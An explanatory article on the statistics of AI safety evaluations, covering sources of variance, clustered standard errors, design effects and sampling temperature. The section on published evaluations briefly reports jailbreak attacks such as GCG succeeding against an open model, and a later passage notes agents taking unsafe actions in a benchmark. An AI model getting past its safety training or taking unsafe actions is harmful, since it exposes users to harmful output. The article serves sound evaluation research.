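# Which sources of variance safety evaluations must model to support their claims

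## What a safety evaluation measures and what its error bar covers

A safety evaluation estimates how often an AI model does something harmful. For a large language model, the test usually consists of a set of requests, the model's answers and a verdict on each answer. The result is a harm rate, the share of scored units labeled "harmful". The unit may be a single answer, a prompt or a whole conversation, and the same transcripts can give quite different rates depending on which the evaluator counts. Developers and regulators use harm rates when deciding whether a model is fit for release, and researchers use them to find out whether a safeguard works.

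A harm rate is an estimate that would change somewhat if the test were repeated, and the error bar is supposed to show by how much. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), current practice at best reports the variation from repeated sampling at identical settings. Whether that is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

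### From the deployment population to the claim

The claim usually concerns a deployment population, meaning the users, requests and settings the model will have after release. Evaluators cannot test on all of it, and it does not exist before release, so they write or collect prompts to represent it. A different set of prompts from the same source would have given a different score, and the variation across such sets is the prompt-sampling variance. The source may also differ from real use, as when evaluators use blunt one-line requests in English to represent long conversations in many languages.

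When the model answers the prompts, it normally chooses each word or word fragment with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Its answers to the same prompt therefore vary, and the resulting variation in the score is called generation variance. Training also involves random choices, so a second run of the same recipe with another random seed would produce a slightly different model, perhaps with a different harm rate. The error bar should include this training-run variance only if the claim is about the recipe rather than the finished model.

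Next, a grader scores each answer against a rubric, the written definition and instructions for deciding what is harmful. The grader may be a person (a rater) or another language model (a judge model). If a grader gives the same answer different labels on different days, the scores contain grader noise, which averaging reduces. Scoring more answers does not reduce grader error, which is a consistent mistake such as labeling polite refusals as compliance. Two graders can also interpret the same rubric differently, and two rubrics can differ in what they count as harmful.

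Finally, the evaluator averages the labels and makes a claim. A claim's estimand is the exact quantity it is about. "This judge model labelled 4% of these answers harmful" and "4% of next month's answers will be harmful" use the same number but have different estimands. The first needs no error bar because it only reports a count, while the second depends on every step above.

### A hypothetical evaluation and its standard error

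For example, an evaluator might take 400 harmful requests from 40 template families. A template family is a group of requests that share a frame, such as a story in which a character explains how to do something dangerous, with different details filled in. The model answers each request 5 times, for a total of 2,000 answers. One judge model scores them all under one rubric and labels 80 harmful, a harm rate of 4%.

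The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value around which repeated estimates would scatter. For a share p among n independent observations, the textbook formula is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0044,

or 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from about 3.1% to 4.9%. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, intervals built in this way will contain the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions.

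The formula makes the strong assumption that the 2,000 answers are independent, although each request produced five of them and groups of requests share a template. It also has no term for the judge model or the rubric, because the evaluation used only one of each. How much the interval should widen depends on the size of each source of variation, and only some of those sizes can be estimated from the 2,000 labels.

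### Variance and bias

Variance is the average squared distance of repeated results from their mean, and the standard error is the square root of an estimate's variance. Bias is the distance between the mean of those repeated results and the truth. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings agree perfectly with one another but are all wrong. An estimate's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, but a confidence interval ordinarily reflects only the variance.

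If the judge model in the example misses half of all harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, the true harm rate is about 8% when the evaluator reports 4%. Increasing the sample from 2,000 answers to 200,000 would shrink the naive interval to a tenth of its width, but it would still centre on 4%.

A mismatch between the test prompts and real use is mostly bias, and so is a wrong rubric. Each pushes the score in one direction every time the evaluator repeats the test, so a narrow interval can hide them completely. Part of their effect can be reported as variance if the evaluator tries several prompt sources or several defensible rubrics and measures how much the score moves between them, but this doesn't show which rubric is right. Messing makes the same distinction, and leaves the correctness of the judge and the coverage of the test to checks against outside ground truth.

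For the part that is variance, the law of total variance gives a way to trace it to its sources. Let Y be 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let X be the prompt. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X]).

The total variance of the labels equals the average variance among answers to the same prompt plus the variance between the prompts' harm rates. For example, if a model never gives a harmful answer to half of its prompts and gives one 20% of the time to the other half, its overall harm rate is 10% and the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance within prompts is 0 for the first half and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second, which averages to 0.08. The two harm rates each differ from the overall rate by 0.1, so the variance between prompts is 0.1² = 0.01, and the two parts add up to 0.09.

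Another model might have the same 10% harm rate because it always complies with one prompt in ten and always refuses the rest. Its total variance is also 0.09, but all of it is between prompts, so asking it each question five times would give the evaluator no more information than asking once.

The same step works for any further factor, such as the template family or the judge, and splits the total variance into components. Some components come from a single factor and others from two factors acting together, as when one judge is strict about drugs and lenient about everything else. If the effects are independent, their variances add. In an average, each component shrinks only as the evaluator adds more levels of its own factor. For example, using more prompts doesn't reduce the component for judges, which falls only with the number of judges.

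In simulations, Messing found that naive 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the shift in the estimate caused by the particular judge and wording stayed the same size. In the paper's applications to safety and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

### Fixed and random factors

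An evaluator must treat a factor as random, and include its variance in the error bar, if the claim generalises over it. This is the case when the levels tested stand for others that the evaluator did not test. If the claim concerns only the levels tested, the factor is fixed. In the example, the judge model is fixed if the claim is "harmful according to this judge". It is random if the claim is simply "harmful" and another competent judge would have served just as well. The evaluator cannot tell from the data which treatment is right, because the same 2,000 labels are compatible with both claims.

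Intervals can also be too wide because they include too many sources of variance. Messing computes intervals that allow for variation across new judges and reports that, when the target is a fixed panel of judges, they contain the true value 99 to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a critique of the statistics used in experiments on language. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell its central thought experiment, which Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people in fact handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many participants on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A second experimenter picks other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results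 would probably hold up with new participants, as long as the words stayed the same. Both experimenters accounted for the sampling of people but treated their chosen words as if they were the whole language.

Ball and colleagues then use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to show the same mistake. They asked it to count how often the word "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 items, with 500 trials for each version of the question. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list, and 76.2% when a reworded question came after it. The usual formula gives the first figure a margin of error of about 4.4 points. That margin covers the sampling of lists but assumes that wording makes no difference, so it is only a lower bound on the uncertainty of a general claim that the model can count. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) also applies Clark's argument to language-model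 evaluation, and recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate fixed and random factors together.

Clark's critique changed practice in psychology, though not always as he intended. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, complained that many investigators ran one test across participants and another across words, and assumed that two significant results guaranteed generalisation to both, which Clark had not recommended. They also argued that the ordinary test across participants is often correct, particularly when the experimenter has controlled differences between items by matching or counterbalancing them. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the uncorrected tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have in extreme cases, but the corrected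 tests were very conservative when items varied little.

For safety evaluations, the reply is strongest when an evaluator compares two models on the same requests. An unusually provocative set of requests will tend to raise both harm rates, so much of its effect cancels in the difference, though one model may still be particularly weak against the requests chosen. Clark's point applies in full to a single model's harm rate, because there is no second rate to subtract.

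*The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2020) extends Clark's argument about words to everything in a study that could have been different without changing the research question, such as the task, the instructions, the site and the experimenter. Leaving such a factor out of a statistical model amounts to assuming that its effect is exactly zero. Yarkoni's main example is a replication study with more than 2,000 participants at 31 sites, which tested whether describing a criminal's face in words makes people worse at recognising it later. Every participant watched the same video, so the study had data on how results varied across people but not across videos. It nonetheless reported a "robust" effect.

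To see how much this mattered, Yarkoni refitted the model with an assumed variance for the choice of video. A variance of 0.05, smaller than the 0.075 estimated for differences between sites, widened the 95% interval enough to include zero. The hypothetical safety evaluation has the same problem because it uses only one judge model and one rubric. We cannot estimate from its data how much another judge would have changed the score, and the naive formula treats that change as zero.

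*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a published commentary, rejects the diagnosis, arguing that the universe of possible ways to measure a psychological concept cannot be defined and that such concepts do not reduce to their measurements anyway. If so, a study's video cannot count as a random draw from any population. This is a serious difficulty for the broadest safety claims, because nobody can list all possible harmful requests, and 40 template families that evaluators thought up are not a random sample of them. The difficulty is smaller for a claim about next month's traffic on one product, since those requests will exist and the company that runs the product could sample them. The objection is therefore a reason for evaluators to state narrower claims, but it does not justify leaving a factor out of the error bar when the claim plainly generalises over that factor.

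### Noise in published safety evaluations

In the position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give evidence that these sources of variation cause problems in safety research. They examined the pipeline for evaluating jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training, and found noise and bias at every stage.

The commonly used sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500 items, and some studies test on as few as 40 of them. Many of the prompts are repetitive, and nearly all are short, single-turn requests in English. With 150 prompts and 75 successful attacks, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the attack success rate. Even this interval assumes that the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt and that new prompts would come from the same source as the old ones.

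Technical details that papers often leave out can also change the result. The team ran a well-known attack, GCG, against one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in several versions that a careful researcher might have chosen. They varied the template that formats the conversation, the filter on the characters the attack may use, and the numerical precision of the model. The attack succeeded in between 71% and 85% of cases, and in 47% when they removed the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Most studies in the field also have the model pick its most probable word at every step, which leaves out the generation variance present in the product, where users usually receive randomly sampled answers.

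At the grading stage, the team compared two widely used judge models on more than 5 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. A gap that varies with the model under test is worse than a constant one because it can change which of two models appears safer.

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Small prompt sets make research faster and cheaper, and they can be enough when an effect is large. One team needed only 50 prompts to show that its attacks almost always succeeded. Imperfect judge models are the only practical way to grade at scale, and machine learning has kept advancing despite flawed metrics. These are good reasons to tolerate noise when testing whether an attack works at all, but they carry less weight when a release decision depends on whether a harm rate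 is 2% or 4%. With 50 independent prompts, one answer to each and a true harm rate of 4%, an evaluator would see two harmful answers on average, and none about one time in eight.

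## Which prompts were drawn, and why related prompts count for less

An error bar for the choice of prompts makes sense only if the prompts stand for others that the evaluator could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this assumption explicit by supposing that the questions in a test are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. The score on prompt i is then

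s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the model's average score on that prompt and ε_i is the random part, which changes if the model answers again. If the n prompts are independent draws, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √(Var(s) / n),

where Var(s) is the sample variance of the n scores. When every score is 0 or 1, this is practically the same as the textbook formula √(p(1 − p) / n).

Since safety prompts are hardly ever random draws, the assumption supports only a claim about "prompts like these", produced in the same way.

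### A fixed list or a sample

An evaluator could also treat the benchmark as a fixed list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two readings. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to them.

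The same distinction applies to harm rates. "The model answers 4% of these 400 requests harmfully" is a claim about a fixed list, so its only sampling uncertainty comes from the randomness of the model's answers. This claim is useful, for example, when a developer checks whether an updated model still refuses everything the old one refused. To claim that the model answers 4% of requests like these harmfully, an evaluator must also account for prompt-sampling variance.

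Keller and colleagues ran simulations and tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual interval, based on the standard deviation divided by √n, was valid for generalized accuracy (on the wider population of questions) but much too wide for benchmark accuracy (on the fixed list). Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators who don't say which accuracy they are estimating could defend either conclusion with the same data.

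The team also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an underlying capability for each AI model and treat the difficulty of each question as a random effect. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. That extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, some of which can be checked using the fitted models.

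The mixed models also estimated how difficult each question was for the 22 models, and these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. They also separated the variance between questions from the variance within them. Models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore mostly need new questions to measure the table task more precisely, while repeating the existing questions would help more on the logic task.

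### The clustered standard error

Both the textbook formula and the simple average's interval assume that each prompt is a separate draw. Many benchmarks break this assumption by design. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of social bias in the Bangladeshi context, expands each template into eight questions by varying the context, the question wording and the answer order. If a model does poorly on one template, it will probably fail several of that template's questions.

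Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. It starts from the general rule for the variance of an average:

Var(s̄) = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j Cov(s_i, s_j).

If the prompts are independent, the covariance between any two different prompts is zero, so only the terms with i = j remain. These add up to Var(s)/n, the square of the naive standard error.

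Now suppose that the evaluator draws whole clusters independently of one another. The covariance between prompts in different clusters is still zero, but the covariances inside each cluster remain. Their true values are unknown, so the formula estimates each one from the data, as the product of the two prompts' deviations from the average score. With s_{i,c} for the score on prompt i in cluster c, this gives

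SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄).

The product of two prompts' deviations is positive when both score above average or both score below it. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the naive error. If all prompts in a cluster always get the same score, the cluster counts as a single observation. An easier way to calculate the same squared standard error is to add up the deviations in each cluster, square each total, sum the squares and divide by n².

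If the hypothetical evaluation with 400 requests in 40 template families of ten has only one answer per request, and 16 answers are harmful, the harm rate is 4% and the naive standard error is 0.98 percentage points. Suppose the harmful answers all come from four families, four in each. At the average rate, a family of ten would have 0.4 harmful answers, so the deviations add up to 3.6 in each of the four families and to −0.4 in each of the other 36. The squares of these totals sum to 4 × 12.96 + 36 × 0.16 = 57.6. Dividing by 400² and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 1.90 points. The 95% interval widens from 2.1–5.9% to 0.3–7.7%.

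If the same 16 harmful answers had come from 16 different families, the clustered standard error would have been 0.77 points, less than the naive one. Clustering can lower the standard error when harmful answers are spread more evenly across families than chance would spread them. In *BanglaBBQ*, the correct answer is "unknown" for four of each template's eight basic questions, so a model that always answers "unknown" would score 50% on every template, and a new draw of templates would not change its score.

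Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three popular tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. On DROP the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the naive one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM and 1.10 on RACE-H. It was higher on DROP than on RACE-H partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has only three or four.

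### Design effect and effective sample size

These ratios are easier to compare across tests after squaring, which gives the design effect. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have given. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, it depends on the size of the clusters and on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

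ρ = Var(between) / (Var(between) + Var(within)).

For clusters of equal size m, the design effect is approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ. When sizes differ, the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for m. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would have been equally informative.

For 400 prompts in families of ten with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the effective sample size is 400 / 1.9, or about 210. At a harm rate of 4%, the standard error rises from 0.98 to 1.35 percentage points. The concentrated failures in the worked example correspond to a correlation of about 0.3.

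The formula also shows that adding new families raises the effective sample size more than adding the same number of prompts to existing families. Doubling the test with 40 new families of ten raises the effective sample size from 210 to 421, while adding ten prompts to each existing family raises it only to 276. With 40 families and ρ = 0.1, it cannot exceed 40 / 0.1 = 400, however many prompts each family has.

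In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same formula to safety prompts but cautions that the effective sample size is only an approximation. An exact binomial interval requires a whole number of independent trials, so an evaluator shouldn't simply replace 400 with 210. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each cluster have its own harm rate, or another method that represents the dependence directly.

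DROP, MGSM and RACE-H are capability tests, and harmful answers may not cluster to the same degree. Direct measurements on safety tests are scarce. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models, and none gave the dependence structure needed to calculate an effective sample size. More broadly, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers contain any statistics.

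Outside safety, these correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models that cite sources name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, about 45 questions come from each rule, and the average correlation within rules was 0.896. As a result, thousands of questions gave only about as much information as 130 independent ones, and accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error for a model scoring 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

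| Test | Cluster | Mean size | ρ | Design effect | Effective share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (Miller) | Passage | 3.3 | 0.09* | 1.2 | 83% |
| MGSM (Miller) | Problem | 10 | 0.28* | 3.5 | 28% |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 17% |
| DROP (Miller) | Passage | 16 | 0.54* | 9.3 | 11% |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | 45 | 0.90 | about 40 | 2–3% |

*Calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors and the mean cluster size.

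At the other extreme, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Arena, a platform where people compare two models' answers to prompts. People rarely reuse a prompt there, and allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors (the median ratio of adjusted to unadjusted errors was 1.000). Correlation is therefore a much greater problem for tests that expand a few ideas into many prompts than for samples of varied user requests, although requests from one user could still be related.

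The evidence doesn't support a standard correction for template families in safety tests. A design effect of 1.9 is plausible, but so is one of 4 or more. Evaluators can estimate the design effect from their own results, without running more tests, if they record which family each prompt came from.

### Choosing the cluster

A prompt can belong to several groups at once. It may be one of five paraphrases of a request and share a template, scenario, and harm category with other prompts. Clustering by each of these gives a different standard error, and the largest isn't automatically the right one.

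Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether to adjust depends on how the data came about and what population the claim concerns. Correlation within clusters isn't enough reason to adjust. An adjustment is necessary if the researcher sampled clusters and the population contains clusters outside the sample. It is also necessary if the researcher assigned a treatment to whole clusters, as when an evaluator tries a new safeguard on some template families and keeps the old one for the rest.

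Their simulation shows how much adjusting for clustering can inflate standard errors when neither condition holds. They built a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment whose effect was +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half. They sampled 1% of all units at random, which brought every cluster into the sample. Over 10,000 repetitions, 95% intervals from the ordinary robust standard error contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was about seven times as large, and its intervals contained the true value every time. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered error would have been correct, but nobody can tell from the sample alone which situation applies.

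The rule for fixed and random factors also applies to groups of prompts. A harm category is usually fixed, because a developer's policy lists the categories and the test covers all of them. The evaluator should then give each category a suitable weight rather than treat the list as a sample. Template families and scenarios are usually random, because the claim extends to requests that are not in the test. When random groups are nested, clustering at the highest level also accounts for correlation within the lower levels. For example, clustering by template family allows for correlation among paraphrases of one request and among several answers to one prompt.

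*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) is a safety benchmark with 480 prompts in six domains of biomedical risk. The prompts come from 24 scenarios, each written in four styles of framing with five variants per style. *BioDisclose* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios. If the correlation within scenarios were 0.1, the 480 prompts would provide about as much information as 166 independent ones, and at 0.3, about as much as 72. Every scenario appears in all four framings, so clustering by scenario treats the framings as fixed. A claim about framings in general would also need a variance component for framing, which can be estimated only roughly from four framings.

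Other safety tests have clustered their prompts by source material. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has 1,249 test cases derived from 152 source trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions. It computes its intervals by resampling the source trajectories, keeping all the cases derived from each one together.

Even a very small correlation can matter when clusters are very large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyzes MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For the models ranked third and fourth, the correlation of score differences within subjects was only 0.0002, but with about 860 questions per subject, the design effect was 1.19. A claim about only these 14 subjects doesn't require clustering by subject, but a claim about academic knowledge in general does, and then there are only 14 clusters to work with.

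### When there are few clusters

The clustered formula relies on having many clusters, however many prompts each one contains. One problem is that it measures deviations from the sample average, which is always closer to the data than the unknown true average is. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or 2.5% too small for 40 clusters and 10% too small for ten. Multiplying by G/(G − 1) corrects this simple case. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) shows that unbalanced clusters lead to a downward bias even when all errors are independent with equal variance. When errors are correlated within clusters, the bias can go either way.

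The estimated standard error is also noisy when there are few clusters. Evaluators commonly allow for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution, such as 2.09 for 20 clusters or 2.78 for five. This helps less when failures are rare and concentrated. If all of a model's failures came from 5% of prompt families, a random draw of 20 families would include none of those families 36% of the time. The evaluator would then see no failures and calculate a standard error of zero.

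*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several methods of computing intervals on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. When the questions were clustered, neither the naive nor the clustered formula achieved the intended coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate did so across the sample sizes tested. This test favoured the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the distributions it assumed. With other distributions, its coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard formulas and often better.

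Bowyer and colleagues also found that the bootstrap performed poorly with little data. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Safety benchmarks often use a cluster version of the method, which can leave few units to resample. *AURA-Eval* has 152 clusters, but *BioDisclose* has 24. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how well models defend against social engineering, has 20 scenario families. It states that its intervals describe variation across these constructed families and are not guarantees about deployment.

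The choice of method affects some conclusions more than others. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) had 22 task clusters. The usual clustered formula gave a p-value of 0.0002, while the wild cluster bootstrap, which is designed for small numbers of clusters, gave 0.0018. The second is about nine times as large, but both are far below 0.05.

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), whether a result about harmful compliance was significant depended on the choice of test. The study had 84 answers for each of 20 items. The standard large-sample test gave p = 0.025, and a cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18. The effect kept its direction in 99.5% of the resamples, but harmful answers were so rare that some resamples had almost none, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result, which is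 hard to accept because large-sample tests are also unreliable with 20 clusters. The direction of the effect looks fairly stable, but its significance is unsettled, and more answers to the same 20 items would do little to settle it.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, much of the prompt-sampling variance cancels. To take advantage of this, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each prompt, d_i = s_{A,i} − s_{B,i}, and treating the differences as a single sample:

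SE(paired) = √(Var(d) / n).

Testing both models on the same prompts, rather than on two separate sets, lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n. If both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance. Miller's example with these values gives a reduction of one third, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The error carries over into the paper's estimate that detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions. The corrected figure is about 730.

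Related prompts remain a problem after pairing, because one model may be unusually weak against one template. The clustered version handles this by applying the earlier formula to the differences:

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_{i,c} − d̄)(d_{j,c} − d̄) ).

Model A in the worked example gave four harmful answers in each of four families. Suppose model B answers 12 of those 16 requests harmfully, three in each family, along with 16 others, for a harm rate of 7%. If the two rates are treated as coming from separate sets of prompts, the difference is 3 points with a standard error of 1.61, and the 95% interval just includes zero. Pairing the answers by prompt reduces the standard error to 1.11 and gives an interval of 0.8 to 5.2 points. But if model B's 16 extra failures all come from two families, eight in each, then pairing by prompt and clustering by family gives a standard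 error of 2.83 and an interval of −2.6 to 8.6. Model B is clearly worse on this list of prompts, but it is uncertain whether it would be worse on newly written families.

An evaluator should therefore cluster the differences rather than multiply their standard error by a design effect calculated from the raw scores. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its four models, which all answered the same prompts. Its design effect of 5.90 applies to comparisons between groups of prompts, but using it for comparisons between models would have adjusted the standard error in the wrong direction.

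Some comparisons hold up under clustering. *AURA-Eval* paired scenarios that offered the agent a safe path with versions that did not. All 20 models took unsafe actions more often when there was no safe path, and every clustered interval for the difference excluded zero. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons drawn from 200 sets of related papers. Resampling whole sets widened the intervals by 11 to 27%, but the models ranked the same in all 10,000 resamples. But in *DiagnosticIQ*, three leading models that scored within a point of one another were no longer statistically separable once the analysis accounted for the underlying rules.

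## Different answers to the same prompt

A harm rate can change when an evaluator reruns the same prompts, because the model may comply with a few requests it refused the first time.

Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it computes a score ℓ for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

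P(token i) = exp(ℓ_i / T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that only two first words are plausible in reply to a harmful request, and that "Sorry" scores two points more than "Sure". At a temperature of 1, the model begins with "Sure" 12% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 2% of the time. Temperature zero means, by convention, that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, a single different word near the start can turn a refusal into compliance.

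### Variation at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but to 101 when the two small numbers are added first. A model's scores come from a great many such sums.

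Rounding makes a model's scores vary only when the order of addition changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes, crediting work by He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses a way of adding that suits the batch's size. A request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many others are in its batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed only controls the sampling.

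Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect by running text through a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The highest-scoring token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and in none when they repeated the unbatched run. All 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart.

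At a rate of 0.19% per token, a 365-token answer would have an even chance of containing at least one change if the changes were independent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between single and batched processing without the paper's proposed remedy. That test used a coarser number format, in which changes are more common. With a finer 32-bit format, the team found no changes in 32,640 steps, but this format needs about twice the memory and computation.

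A quick check can easily miss the problem. For one model, batching changed the gap between the leading scores in more than half of the steps on 256-token sequences but had no effect on 512-token sequences. An evaluator who tested only the longer sequences would wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same answer.

A changed token doesn't necessarily change the verdict. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it can probably change borderline refusals but not firm ones. The effect on a whole test can be large. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Atil and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy could fluctuate by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero.

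### Several answers per prompt

The obvious way to reduce generation variance is to collect several answers to each prompt and average their scores. For K answers to each of n independent prompts, Miller gives the variance of the overall score as

Var(s̄) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n,

where Var(x) is the variance between the prompts' average scores and E[σ²] is the average variance among answers to the same prompt. Extra answers shrink only the second term. Once E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x), further answers make little difference.

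In Miller's worked case, each answer scores 0 or 1, and the prompts' average scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes Var(x) equal to 1/12. The answers to a prompt with average score x have a variance of x(1 − x), which comes to 1/6 on average. With one answer per prompt, the variance of the overall score is (1/12 + 1/6)/n, or 1/(4n), and with K answers it is that figure multiplied by

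(1 + 2/K) / 3.

Sampling two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third, sampling four reduces it by half, and sampling six reduces it by five ninths. Sampling more answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the variance between prompts remains.

Safety tests may differ greatly from Miller's case, where ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, is 1/3. In general, sampling K answers per prompt multiplies the variance of the mean score by ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. In the earlier example of a model that complies 20% of the time with half of its prompts and never with the rest, ρ is 1/9, so five answers per prompt reduce that variance by 71%.

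If new prompts take no effort to write, spreading a fixed number of answers over more prompts is at least as good as repeating each prompt. In Miller's case, 400 prompts with five answers each give a variance 2.3 times as large as 2,000 prompts with one answer each. Repetition makes sense when good prompts are hard to write, or when the evaluator wants to know about individual prompts. It is also the right method for a claim about a fixed list of prompts, where the error approaches zero as K grows.

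Miller also suggests removing generation variance by using the model's probability for the correct token. This works for multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, but a grader usually needs a complete answer to judge whether it is harmful.

### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove generation variance, unless the claim is about the model at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and may not reduce the noise.

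The argument uses a true/false test that the model answers with one token. Suppose that at temperature 1 the prompts' average scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so averages above one half become 1 and those below become 0. This removes the variance among answers to the same prompt but triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature doesn't help an evaluator who samples one answer per prompt. An evaluator who samples several answers per prompt gets a noisier result, because averaging identical answers doesn't reduce the variance.

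Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Generation variance was larger than prompt-sampling variance at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while total variance stayed about the same.

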